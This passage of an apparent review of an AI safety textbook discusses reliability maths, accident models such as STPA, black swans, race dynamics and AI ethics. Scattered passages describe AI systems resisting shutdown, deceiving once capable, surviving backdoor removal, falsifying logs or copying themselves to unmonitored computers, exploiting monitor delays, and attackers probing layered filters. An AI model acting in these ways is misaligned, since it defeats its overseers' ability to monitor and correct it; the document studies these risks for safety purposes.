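k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that is 99.9% reliable fails with probability 0.001, which gives k = 3. Each extra nine cuts failures by a factor of 10. Going from 99% to 99.99% is a bigger improvement than going from 40% to 80%, because it cuts failures by a factor of 100 instead of 3.

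If the uses are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is pⁿ:

| Reliability per use | Nines | Average uses until the first failure | Chance of no failure in 100 uses | Chance of no failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 0.003% | Almost none |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

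An AI system that handles millions of requests a day needs many more nines of reliability than a system people use occasionally. But the number of nines doesn't measure how severe the failures are. A game-playing program and a self-driving car may both make one mistake in 1,000 decisions, but the car's mistakes can kill people.

The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful for AI. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and an input that confuses one copy will probably confuse the others. The company might see no failures for months and then thousands in a day.

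### Eight principles of safe design

Hendrycks lists eight principles that engineers use to make systems safer, and recommends building them in from the start:

| Principle | Meaning | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Have a backup for every critical part | A moral parliament, so that no single ethical theory decides what a system does |
| Transparency | Let operators understand the system well enough to use it safely | Research into how a model reaches its decisions |
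| Separation of duties | Let nobody control the whole process | Several specialised models instead of one general model |
| Least privilege | Give each agent only the access it needs | No internet connection or administrator rights unless the task requires them |
| Fail-safes | Make sure the system is safe even when it fails | An agent that stops when its confidence in a decision is too low |
| Antifragility | Learn from failures and near misses | A model that goes on learning from its mistakes after release |
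| Negative feedback | Counteract changes before they run out of control | A monitor that disconnects or resets a system that is gaining too much power |
| Defence in depth | Use many layers of protection | Scaling up gradually, testing for dangerous abilities, releasing in stages and monitoring afterwards |

The principles can conflict. Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning from Twitter users after its release in 2016, as an antifragile system should, and soon posted racist and sexist remarks. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Redundancy can also confuse operators, because several monitoring systems may give them contradictory instructions.

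Hendrycks also suggests a kill switch as a fail-safe. The chapter's example of a fail-safe is a lift whose brakes clamp shut automatically when the cables lose tension. A kill switch is weaker because someone has to notice the problem and press it, and Thornley's work on shutdown shows that a capable agent may have reasons to interfere. An agent that stops when it is unsure is closer to the lift brake, but only if its confidence is well calibrated.

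### Swiss cheese, bow ties and shared failures

Accident models are theories of how accidents happen. In the Swiss cheese model, each safety measure is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Adding safety measures or reducing their weaknesses makes this less likely.

Hendrycks gives an example with three layers. Fine-tuning makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" prevents 90% of the harmful actions that remain, and a watchdog system catches 90% of the rest. Each layer fails 10% of the time, so all three fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the time. Combining three layers that each have one nine of reliability (90%) therefore gives three nines (99.9%).

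This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause. For instance, all three layers might rely on the same language model, which does not recognise a dangerous chemical under an unusual name. The shared cause arises 5% of the time and defeats every layer at once, so the chance that all three fail is about 5%, fifty times the original estimate. Seven more layers with the same weakness would leave that chance at about 5%.

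Hendrycks warns that layers can interact in unexpected ways, but also writes that it often seems reasonable to assume each new layer removes 90% of the remaining risk. That assumption is too generous for AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven general ways they can fail, and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these failures. One is that a safety measure makes a system less useful, so companies are unwilling to adopt it. Another is that AI abilities improve so suddenly that methods that worked on earlier systems stop working.

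Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite an experiment in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor from a language model.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons. In the example above, replacing one of the three layers with an unrelated layer that fails 20% of the time would reduce the chance of total failure from about 5% to about 1%. They also suggest keeping some alternatives in reserve, such as Thornley's POST agents, in case ordinary training starts to produce systems that resist shutdown.

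The bow tie model is a diagram with a possible accident in the middle, measures to prevent it on the left, and measures to limit the damage on the right. A climber can chalk their hands to prevent a fall and put down a mat to soften one. For proxy gaming, Hendrycks puts control of an AI system's drive for power on the left and anomaly detection on the right.

zeshen thought that CAIS had put monitoring on the wrong side. An alarm that detects a wet floor does not soften anyone's fall, but it does warn people to walk around the puddle. Woodside replied that anomaly detection can stop people from using an AI system in a dangerous situation, which sounds like prevention and so rather supports zeshen. The answer depends on the event in the middle. If that event is an agent starting to game its goal, then detecting it early limits the damage, as Hendrycks says. If the event is the damage itself,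 the same detector is preventive.

zeshen's other point about the bow tie matters more. If the event in the middle is human extinction, there is nothing to put on the right, so prevention has to do all the work.

### Accidents without a broken part

The Swiss cheese model, the bow tie model and fault tree analysis all treat an accident as a chain of events in which some part or safeguard fails. Engineers using fault tree analysis start from a bad outcome and work backwards through its possible causes. Hendrycks writes that safety engineers now largely consider these methods too simple for systems in which people and technology interact.

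NASA's Mars Polar Lander had thrusters to slow its descent and sensors on its legs to detect the landing, so that the software could turn the thrusters off. When the legs unfolded above the surface in 1999, the sensors registered the movement as a landing, so the software turned off the thrusters and the spacecraft crashed. Every part had done what its designers intended, so making the parts more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

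Looking for a single cause can also hide the conditions that made an accident likely. In 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. One explanation is that workers let water into the pipes. Another is that managers neglected safety systems and training, so some other mistake would probably have caused a disaster eventually. The second explanation is more useful for preventing accidents elsewhere.

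In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well people manage them. A system is complex if its parts interact in more ways than anyone can foresee, and tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Extra safety features may even increase the risk by adding complexity.

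Other researchers replied by pointing to high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their staff report and study near misses, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely and practise dealing with surprises. Anyone may raise an alarm, and the people with the most relevant knowledge make the decisions, whatever their rank.

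AI companies could copy these habits, but they lack some of the conditions that may have made the habits work. Nuclear plant operators understand their technology almost completely and have had decades to learn from mistakes, while AI developers do not fully understand their models and replace them frequently. Safety is also central to an airline's business, since few people would fly with one that often crashed, whereas an AI company may lose customers by delaying a product to make it safer. Some of the examples are also not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for instance, leave extra time between landings so they can correct errors.

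Hendrycks treats the dispute between the two theories as unresolved. Several of the organisations with good records have had near misses, and these fit either theory. They might show that the organisations were lucky, or that their safeguards worked.

### STAMP and its use on AI

Nancy Leveson, whose work on safety culture had influenced the Pragmatic AI Safety series, developed an alternative called the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, safety is a problem of control. Governments set limits for companies, managers for their staff, and operators for machines. Each level needs accurate information from the one below it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, quotes Leveson's definition of system safety as the management of hazards "through analysis, design and management procedures".

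An analyst using STAMP studies four things:

- **The safety structure:** which dangerous conditions the organisation must avoid, and who or what prevents each one.
- **How the structure deteriorates:** for example, staff may start skipping checks under competitive pressure, and skip more of them when nothing goes wrong.
- **What operators need to know:** including the conditions in which the system may stop working properly.
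- **The surrounding context:** such as a government that wants quick results.

Hendrycks also covers two related models. The engineer Jens Rasmussen mapped responsibility at six levels, from government down to the work itself. Sidney Dekker described how organisations "drift into failure" through small, seemingly harmless decisions. For instance, a company might shorten its safety tests by a day before every release.

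The engineer zeshen agreed that STAMP could deal with causes that the simpler models miss, but complained that the 2022 course introduced it and never used it. STAMP is well known as a way to investigate accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and in 2022 there had been no comparable AI accident to investigate. The textbook chapter still has no worked AI example of STAMP, but it mentions System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a related method that engineers can use while designing a system.

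Others besides CAIS also saw that this tradition was relevant to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already introduced Leveson's lessons to people working on AI, and described safety as a property that emerges from technology, people and institutions together. Researchers have since applied the methods in detail, and that work is the best answer to zeshen's complaint.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published scenario about controlling an AI system. In STPA, the analyst draws the controllers in a system, lists the actions each could take that would make the system unsafe, and traces how those actions might come about. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes of harm that less structured methods may miss, and recommended it as a check on the safety measures that AI companies already use.

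Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, went further by studying a whole company, a hypothetical but typical AI developer that uses agents to write its own code. They reconstructed its safeguards from public documents and used STPA and two related methods for the analysis. They rejected fault trees and bow ties because people might lose control gradually, with no clear event to put at the top of the tree or the middle of the bow tie, and numerical risk models because nobody has reliable probabilities for the steps involved.

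One danger they identified was delay. A monitoring system might correctly flag an agent's change to the code, but only after 30 minutes, by which time the agent could have done much more. The control would then be ineffective even though no part of it had failed. This kind of problem is easy to miss in a Swiss cheese diagram.

They also found about 50 gaps in the published plans. Companies described their access controls and monitoring in some detail but were much vaguer about who sets the policies behind them. Their plans named someone who could expand a deployment, but nobody with the authority to scale it back or to pause or restrict a system.

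These findings are about documents, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned such duties privately. They also warn that other analysts might draw the system differently and find different hazards. A good test would be to have several teams analyze the same company, some with STPA and some without, and compare the results. Even so, their study shows that the approach can produce specific questions for an AI company to answer.

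### When the system fights back

Traditional accident models mostly assume that hazards, such as a slippery floor, have no intent to cause harm. But criminals may deliberately attack an AI system, and the system itself may work against the people overseeing it.

This undermines the probability calculations above. If three independent layers together let through 0.1% of harmful requests, someone who sends 1,000 different requests, even chosen at random, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An attacker who learns from each refusal can search for requests that all three layers miss, and will probably need fewer attempts.

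The chapter also covers deliberate attacks. Hendrycks defines a threat as a hazard with malicious intent and recommends red teaming, in which people try to misuse or sabotage a system so that its owners can fix the weaknesses. Separating duties also limits what a single saboteur can do. But Hendrycks says little about how to adapt the accident models to an opponent that can plan.

A 2026 essay named after Leveson's best-known book, *Engineering a Safer World*, takes up this problem. Its author, who has worked on risk models at the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that a capable AI system could act on every level of the organisation that is supposed to control it, which makes safety partly a security problem. The essay suggests asking how an AI system could interfere at each step as a controller observes what is happening, understands it, decides what to do and acts. For example,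 the system could falsify the logs a company relies on or copy itself to unmonitored computers. AI-assisted lobbying could weaken a regulator's willingness to act.

The objection therefore applies more strongly to the Swiss cheese model than to STAMP. An analyst who has already drawn the connections between controllers can ask how an opponent would break each one, but a list of failure rates is hard to adapt because an opponent can change the rates.

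### Thin tails, long tails and black swans

Even without an opponent, past experience may be a poor guide to the worst that could happen. Hendrycks explains this by contrasting thin-tailed and long-tailed distributions. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, nobody is very far from the average. In a long-tailed one, such as book sales or earthquake strength, a few cases are vastly larger than the rest.

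If a researcher measures 1,000 people with an average height of 170 cm and then adds someone who is 250 cm tall, the average rises by less than a millimetre. If an insurer has records of 1,000 accidents that cost $10,000 each on average and the next one costs $10 billion, the average rises to $10 million, a thousand times what it was. The median, or middle value, hardly changes. An insurer who had set prices using the first 1,000 accidents would be bankrupt.

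The difference comes from how quickly larger events become rarer. The table compares a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes height, with a power law in which an event twice as large is a quarter as likely. Both have the same chance of exceeding two units. For the normal distribution, a unit is one standard deviation above the average.

| Size of event | Normal distribution (thin tail) | Power law (long tail) |
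|---|---|---|
| More than 2 units | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| More than 4 units | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 176 |
| More than 8 units | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 704 |

Someone who saw only the smaller events might not be able to tell the two apart. If they wrongly assumed a thin tail, they would dismiss as impossible something that happens about once in 700 cases.

Small errors in estimating probabilities also matter more when the tail is long. Hendrycks imagines a bet that wins $15 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $10,000 in the other. On average it pays about $5. If it actually loses in three cases out of 1,000, it costs about $15 on average. A government weighing the benefits of a new AI system against a small chance of disaster is in a similar position but knows much less about the odds.

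Hendrycks defines a black swan as a rare and very damaging or influential event that most people could not have predicted. The name refers to the European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Dutch explorers found black ones in Australia in 1697. A large earthquake in California would not be a black swan, because people expect one eventually. Hendrycks counts COVID-19 as a black swan because it surprised most people, although epidemiologists had warned governments for years. This broad definition is useful in practice because it includes some events that organisations can foresee by listening to the right people. Organisations can also look for black swans by imagining failures, studying near misses and red teaming.

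For AI policy, Hendrycks argues that waiting for more evidence is often sensible when tails are thin, but when they are long the next piece of evidence may be a catastrophe. He adds that successful precautions can look like a waste of money because nobody sees the disaster they prevented, and that a good safety record means little for a new technology because rare events have had little time to occur.

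These points justify more caution than past accidents alone would suggest, but they do not establish how much more. Every new technology might have unknown dangers, and Hendrycks acknowledges that proof of safety may be impossible to find. A developer who had to rule out every black swan could never release anything. Hendrycks more practically suggests releasing systems gradually, restricting access to the most powerful ones and deciding in advance who will respond to an emergency.

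### AI as a complex system

According to Hendrycks, black swans are more likely in complex systems, which he defines as systems of many connected parts with features that people cannot, in practice, work out by studying the parts separately. Ant colonies, economies and brains are complex in this sense. A bicycle is not, because anyone can follow the motion from the pedals to the wheels. A gas in a box is not complex either, despite its enormous number of particles, because physicists can calculate its pressure from the particles' average behaviour.

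Features of this kind are emergent. A hundred army ants will walk in circles until they die, but a colony of tens of thousands can hunt and build bridges out of its own members. Hendrycks compares this to language models, which became able to do three-digit arithmetic as developers made them larger, without special training. A dangerous ability might appear in the same way. For example, a model might not attempt deception until it was capable enough to succeed.

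Feedback is another common feature. It occurs when a change in a system leads to further changes that strengthen or weaken the original one. Hendrycks illustrates it with an equation for the size of an animal population, x, as a fraction of the largest that its environment could support:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

Here n counts the generations and r is the growth rate. A small population grows because food is plentiful, and a large one shrinks because food runs out. If r is 3.2, two populations that start at 40.0% and 40.1% of the maximum are both at about 51% after twelve generations. If r is 3.8, one is at 33% and the other at 82%. The rule is simple and contains no randomness, but a tiny error in measuring the starting point can make a long-term forecast useless.

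Feedback could also make AI hard to give up. If AI systems take over some decisions and work much faster than people, companies may need more AI systems to keep up with them and to fix the problems they cause.

Complex systems also organise themselves to some extent. No ant assigns jobs to the others, but more ants forage when the colony finds a large source of food. Developers choose how to train a neural network and how to measure its success, but they do not decide what each part of it will do. That structure develops during training, which is partly why it is hard to understand afterwards.

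Hendrycks draws five lessons for AI safety:

- **Theory alone is not enough.** Drug companies run clinical trials because nobody can predict every effect of a drug on the body, and AI developers will likewise need experiments.
- **Subgoals can displace goals.** A politician who wants to improve people's lives may concentrate on creating jobs, and then approve a factory that poisons the town. An AI agent that splits a long task into smaller ones could make the same mistake.
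- **A safe system may become unsafe when it grows,** because new abilities can emerge.
- **Large systems that work have usually grown from smaller ones that worked,** so developers should start small and scale up carefully.
- **Human oversight is not a guarantee,** because people make mistakes and may be too slow to check an AI system's decisions.

The first of these lessons is difficult to combine with the chapter on safety engineering, because developers must learn by trial and error while avoiding even one error of the worst kind. Hendrycks proposes starting small, which only partly solves the problem because a small system may not show the dangers of a larger one. He admits this but still considers gradual scaling the best option available. It at least gives developers a chance to find problems while they can still correct them.

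Attempts to fix complex systems can also go wrong. In 1989, Mexico City tried to reduce air pollution by using number plates to limit which days people could drive. Some people bought a second car, often an old and dirty one, and pollution eventually rose above its earlier level. The organisers of a 1994 football tournament made any goal in extra time count double. Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals and was leading 2–1 near the end, so its players tried to score an own goal to reach extra time. Both cases resemble proxy gaming because people followed the rule but defeated its purpose.

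Hendrycks suggests that complex systems tend to return to stable states, and that it is better to change the conditions that produce those states than to push against the states themselves. The Netherlands built a large network of cycle paths, for example, and people there now make about 27% of their trips by bicycle. Similarly, reducing competition between AI companies might do more for safety than dealing with each dangerous product separately.

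This advice is plausible, but it is so general that almost any outcome could seem to support it. A policy's failure can be explained by saying that the system returned to its stable state, and its success by saying that the policy changed that state. Hendrycks calls these explanations "largely speculative" and notes that scientists have no standard definition of complexity. Physicists considered superconductivity, in which some cold materials conduct electricity without resistance, to be complex until a theory based on pairs of electrons made it simple. Researchers may one day understand neural networks in a similar way, so calling them complex could describe what researchers currently know more than the networks themselves.

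A defender of the chapter could reasonably reply that it was meant as a way of looking for problems, not as a theory that makes predictions, provided that readers do not treat an analogy with ants as evidence about AI. Several of the lessons are also testable when made specific. Researchers can measure whether an ability appears suddenly as models grow, or whether an agent working on a long task stops following its original instructions. The work on STAMP is testable too, because whether an AI company has given someone the authority to scale back a deployment is a factual question.

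## Ethics, collective action and governance in the textbook

The textbook's middle chapters are about keeping AI from doing harm. In the last three chapters, Hendrycks asks what a safe AI system should try to achieve, why companies and countries might build dangerous systems that none of them wants, and which rules could stop them from doing so.

### What should AI aim for?

The ethics chapter starts with seven common views about what AI should do, such as obeying instructions, being fair and making people happy. They all sound reasonable, but they conflict. An assistant that obeys a smoker's request for cigarettes is not doing what is best for the smoker. Hendrycks examines the main candidates and finds that none is enough by itself:

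| Target | Attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Citizens of a democracy can change it, and generations of disputes have tested it | It permits many harmful acts and can be unjust |
| Fairness | It protects people from discrimination | Its definitions conflict |
| Economic growth | Richer countries tend to have longer lives and better education | Prices leave out unpaid work and harm to third parties |
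| Satisfying preferences | It respects people's own judgement | People choose badly when they are misinformed, addicted or manipulated |
| Happiness | Nearly everyone values it | An AI could produce it by stimulating people's brains |
| Objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship | They explain what a life of mere pleasure lacks | People disagree about the list, and imposing one is paternalistic |

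The law is the baseline for AI behavior, but people in the United States generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, even when they could do so without risk or effort. Most would help anyway, whereas an AI system whose only goal was to obey the law would have no reason to.

Different measures of fairness can conflict mathematically. More than 100 US jurisdictions have used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The program's makers replied that its risk levels were accurate, and both claims can be true.

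Suppose a program labels people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In each group, 60% of the high-risk people and 10% of the low-risk people go on to reoffend, so the labels mean the same thing for everyone. If 50 people reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second, the program must have labelled 80 people high-risk in the first group and only 20 in the second. Among those who did not reoffend, it wrongly labelled 32 out of 50 (64%) as high-risk in the first group, but only 8 out of 80 (10%) in the second. No program can avoid this kind of conflict unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or its predictions are perfect.

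Markets can fail because the worst that can happen to a company is bankruptcy, even if it causes an accident that kills a great many people. Hendrycks imagines a company that could make every employee a thousand times richer by accepting a 0.1% chance of such an accident. The company may take that gamble, though most other people would reject it.

An AI could use three kinds of preferences. It could infer preferences from what people do, but losing at chess does not show that someone wanted to lose. It could ask people what they prefer, as developers do when they train language models on human rankings of their answers, but the people doing the ranking may mark down unwelcome truths. Or it could work out what people would want if they were fully informed. That avoids many mistakes, but the AI might then play opera for someone who loves country music.

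Researchers have trained a model to score how pleasant people would find a situation described in text. It gave −4.6 to diverting a runaway train so that it hits one person instead of three, and −7.9 to doing nothing. Hendrycks suggests using such scores as an "artificial conscience" that makes an agent less likely to choose actions that score below a threshold. Amazon's Alexa once suggested that a ten-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug, and such a filter might have blocked the suggestion. Filtering is easier to defend than telling an AI to maximise the score, because a filter only has to recognise clearly bad outcomes.

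### Adding up wellbeing

An AI that could measure wellbeing would still have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Economists do this with a social welfare function, which turns everyone's wellbeing into a single number. In the textbook's example, a planning committee has to choose one of three projects for three residents:

| Project | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
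| Health clinic | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Education programme | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| Green park | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

A utilitarian function adds up the scores, so the park wins. The maximin function, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the worst-off person, so the education programme wins. (A later passage in the chapter gets these figures wrong and picks the clinic.)

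Maximin has the drawback that one resident who is never satisfied could determine every decision. Hendrycks tentatively favours a compromise that gives extra weight to people who are worse off:

W = (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

Each w is one person's wellbeing, and γ sets the extra weight. When γ is 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. As γ approaches 1, the formula ranks projects by the product of the scores (192, 240 and 210). As γ becomes very large, it ranks them as maximin does. The committee should switch from the park to the education programme when γ passes about 0.57.

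The formula does not determine the right value of γ. Economists can estimate it from people's choices, but that only reveals what people prefer. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi provides an argument for setting γ to 0. He proved that, if individuals are rational in the sense of maximising expected utility, only a utilitarian sum consistently meets two modest conditions. It must rank two outcomes equally when everyone is indifferent between them, and it must rank one outcome above another when the first is better for someone and worse for nobody. Hendrycks presents this theorem but does not say which of its assumptions a supporter of the compromise should reject.

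### Acting without a settled moral theory

People who are unsure which moral theory is true still have to act. In one of the textbook's examples, a murderer asks Alex where a friend is hiding, and Alex can save the friend by lying. Alex has some confidence in three theories: utilitarianism, deontology, and contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that people would agree to.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Contractarianism |
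|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's confidence in the theory | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Moral value of lying under the theory | +500 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Value × confidence | +300 | −300 | +10 |

By following only the most likely theory and lying, Alex would ignore how bad the lie would be if a slightly less likely theory were true.

Alex could instead add up the bottom row. The total is +10, which again favours lying, but only just. If Alex moved one percentage point of confidence from utilitarianism to deontology, the total would be −5 and the advice would reverse. The theories also have no common scale, and lying might need a value of minus infinity under a theory that absolutely forbids it, which would outweigh everything else.

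The third method is the moral parliament from the 2022 course. Alex's parliament would have 60 utilitarian, 30 deontological and 10 contractarian delegates, who negotiate and then vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so if no delegates changed sides, there would be a 70% chance that Alex lies. Because even a small party might win, the others have a reason to compromise, perhaps by having Alex say nothing about the friend's location.

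Hendrycks proposes that AI systems could simulate such a parliament and keep a readable record of its debates. One advantage is that the parliament protects against a version of the winner's curse, the tendency for the highest bidder at an auction to be the one who most overestimated the prize. An AI that uses a single theory to compare millions of actions will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Delegates from other theories could object to that action.

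The voting rule is risky when the stakes are high, though. If negotiations fail, a theory with 1% of the seats has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, even if it recommends extinction. The weighted coin that D'Alessandro discussed has the same problem. A parliament for powerful AI would probably also need a veto on irreversible acts.

### Two developers in a race

Developers who agreed about ethics might still build AI carelessly. The collective action chapter uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. In this game, two people acting in their own interests both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, two AI developers, A and B, each choose between care and speed. The numbers are illustrative. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

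| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. They therefore both rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

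A regulator could change the game by fining developers that rush. With a fine of 1.5, rushing against a careful rival brings only 2.5, so two careful developers will stay careful. But rushing against a rival that rushes still brings 0.5, compared with 0 for being careful, so two developers who distrust each other may both keep rushing. Weak enforcement like this therefore works only if the developers trust each other, whereas a fine of 3 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does.

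Changing what developers value has a similar effect. Suppose each cared about its rival's result half as much as its own. If both were careful, neither would have a reason to rush, since doing so would lower the outcome's value to it from 4.5 to 4. But if both were already rushing, they would still be stuck, because a developer that stopped alone would go from 3 to 2.

Repeated rounds can give developers a reason to be careful even without a regulator. Suppose both developers start out careful, but each will rush forever once the other has rushed. A developer that rushes first gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so a developer can expect no net gain from rushing first when δ is at least 50%. But if both developers know which round is the last, they will both rush in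 it. That leaves no reason for care in the round before, and so on back to the first.

AI developers may not meet these conditions. A company that expects the first very capable system to give it a permanent lead may not care about later rounds, and companies can't easily see whether a rival has skipped a safety test. The table also leaves out the interests of outsiders. Hendrycks gives the example of two shopkeepers who would both profit by raising their prices, at their customers' expense. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could be a safety measure or a cartel, so someone outside the companies needs to check it.

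The chapter also models a race as an auction in which companies bid by accepting risk, and the one that accepts the most wins unless disaster strikes. In this toy model, two equally informed rivals would accept a 33% chance of an outcome as bad as the prize is good. The figure is not a forecast, but it shows how a company could knowingly accept a very large risk.

Cooperation between AI systems would not necessarily be good for people either. In repeated games, an extortionist can cooperate most of the time and defect just often enough that its partner still does best by giving in. Hendrycks worries that AI systems might learn such tactics, and that systems that care deeply about others would be especially easy to threaten.

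### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks then argues that, over many generations of AI systems, competition will tend to favour selfish ones, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense. Selfishness in this sense requires no bad intentions. For example, a parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes ants climb blades of grass, where sheep eat them and the fluke can continue its life cycle.

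The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, and AI plausibly meets them all. Systems differ (variation), new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs (retention), and some spread more than others (differential fitness). For example, a system might spread further if it is hard to switch off because a business depends on it.

The Price equation describes what happens next:

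Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_w(Δz)

The left side is the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next. The first term on the right measures whether systems with the trait leave more successors, and the second measures how the trait changes between a system and its successors.

Suppose half of all systems are hard to switch off, and that these leave 1.2 successors each while the others leave 0.8. The first term is then 0.1. If successors are exact copies, the share that is hard to switch off rises from 50% to 60%. But if developers remove the trait from a quarter of the successors of hard-to-switch-off systems, the second term is −0.15 and the share falls to 45%. Selfishness can therefore fail to spread even when Lewontin's conditions are met, depending on how strongly the market rewards it and how much developers correct it.

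The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) make a related objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They argue that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep. Breeders have made many animals more docile, and AI developers could select for obedience in the same way. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

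The objection is strongest for traits that buyers can see. Hendrycks points out that appearing safe might help a system to spread, and a developer can't breed out a fault that nobody has noticed. The evolutionary argument is weaker where it uses Anthropic as an example. Researchers left OpenAI to found a company that would put safety first, and that company also became commercial. As Hendrycks admits in the chapter, nobody had eliminated the less competitive researchers. They changed course because they expected to fall behind, and the race game already explains that change without evolution.

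### Growth, distribution and rules

The governance chapter discusses how AI might affect economic growth and who would receive the benefits. The ethics chapter gives some of the background. Economists usually assume that machines make workers more productive and so raise wages. Thomas Piketty argues instead that machines can replace workers, in which case the machines' owners will become richer relative to everyone else whenever investments grow faster than the economy. Highly capable AI would make Piketty's view more plausible, because it could replace workers in many more kinds of jobs.

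Distribution also concerns access to AI. In its announcement of the book, the Center for AI Safety described a trade-off between centralised and decentralised access to advanced systems, which is the same tension between misuse and concentrated power that the opening chapter discusses. A related section covers how power might be divided among AI systems.

The chapter then covers tools at several levels, most of which could also change the race game:

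| Level | Tools | Possible effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal form, ownership, internal organisation, assurance | Less pressure to put profit first |
| Country | Standards, liability, targeted taxes, public ownership, information security | Rushing costs more |
| International | Certification for civilian AI; non-proliferation agreements, verification or a monopoly for military AI | Rivals can check on one another |
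| Computing power | Control of AI chips | Inspectors have something physical to count |

Chips are a promising target because developers can't train advanced models without them. Governments can also measure computing power and deny it to particular buyers, which is much harder to do with ideas or software.

The section on national policy also discusses how a country can avoid falling behind. This fits poorly with the previous chapter, which attributes arms races to the fear of falling behind.

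Parts of this discussion are out of date. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable models. The Act identifies those models partly by the computing power used to train them, so compute-based regulation is no longer just a proposal. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The book describes OpenAI as a company with capped profits, but OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The race game is less dated than these details because it applies to any set of rivals.

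### Are ethics and safety really joined?

The title mentions both safety and ethics, and the section on bias is a real attempt to include work from AI ethics. Besides COMPAS, it covers an Amazon recruitment tool that learned from past hiring to score women lower, and a system for matching donated organs that still disadvantaged women after its developers removed patients' sex from the data. Hendrycks recommends independent audits and involving affected people in design, and does not treat bias as a purely technical fault.

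But bias has little connection to the rest of the book. The introduction lists it as a topic of the single-agent safety chapter, yet none of that chapter's section headings mentions it. The best link is a short passage on social media feeds, which companies train to maximise engagement. This can promote inflammatory posts and deepen divisions. That is both a present social harm and a clear case of proxy gaming, so the passage could have introduced both subjects.

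In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two fields using the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier review and from laboratories and researchers, including CAIS. One author assigned each paper up to three categories of risk.

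Several topics appeared almost only in the ethics papers, including software that manages people at work, the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision, data collection without consent, and AI's unequal environmental effects. Ethics researchers would find most of these missing from the textbook. It mentions emissions as a harm that AI companies impose on others, and a lawsuit over COMPAS's secret methods, but gives neither subject a section.

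The study also found seven concerns that the fields share:

- models that people cannot interpret or explain
- poorly specified requirements and capabilities
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- inadequate governance
- a lack of transparency about data
- conditions that differ from those in training
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers share some concerns but often approach them differently. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations that help people affected by a decision, while safety researchers want to understand a model's internals well enough to monitor and control it. The textbook covers several of the shared concerns, mostly from a safety perspective.

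Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the papers had become more similar over time, with safety research moving towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may have made all recent abstracts sound more alike. Their sample left out blog posts, where much safety research first appears, so the study may understate the remaining differences.

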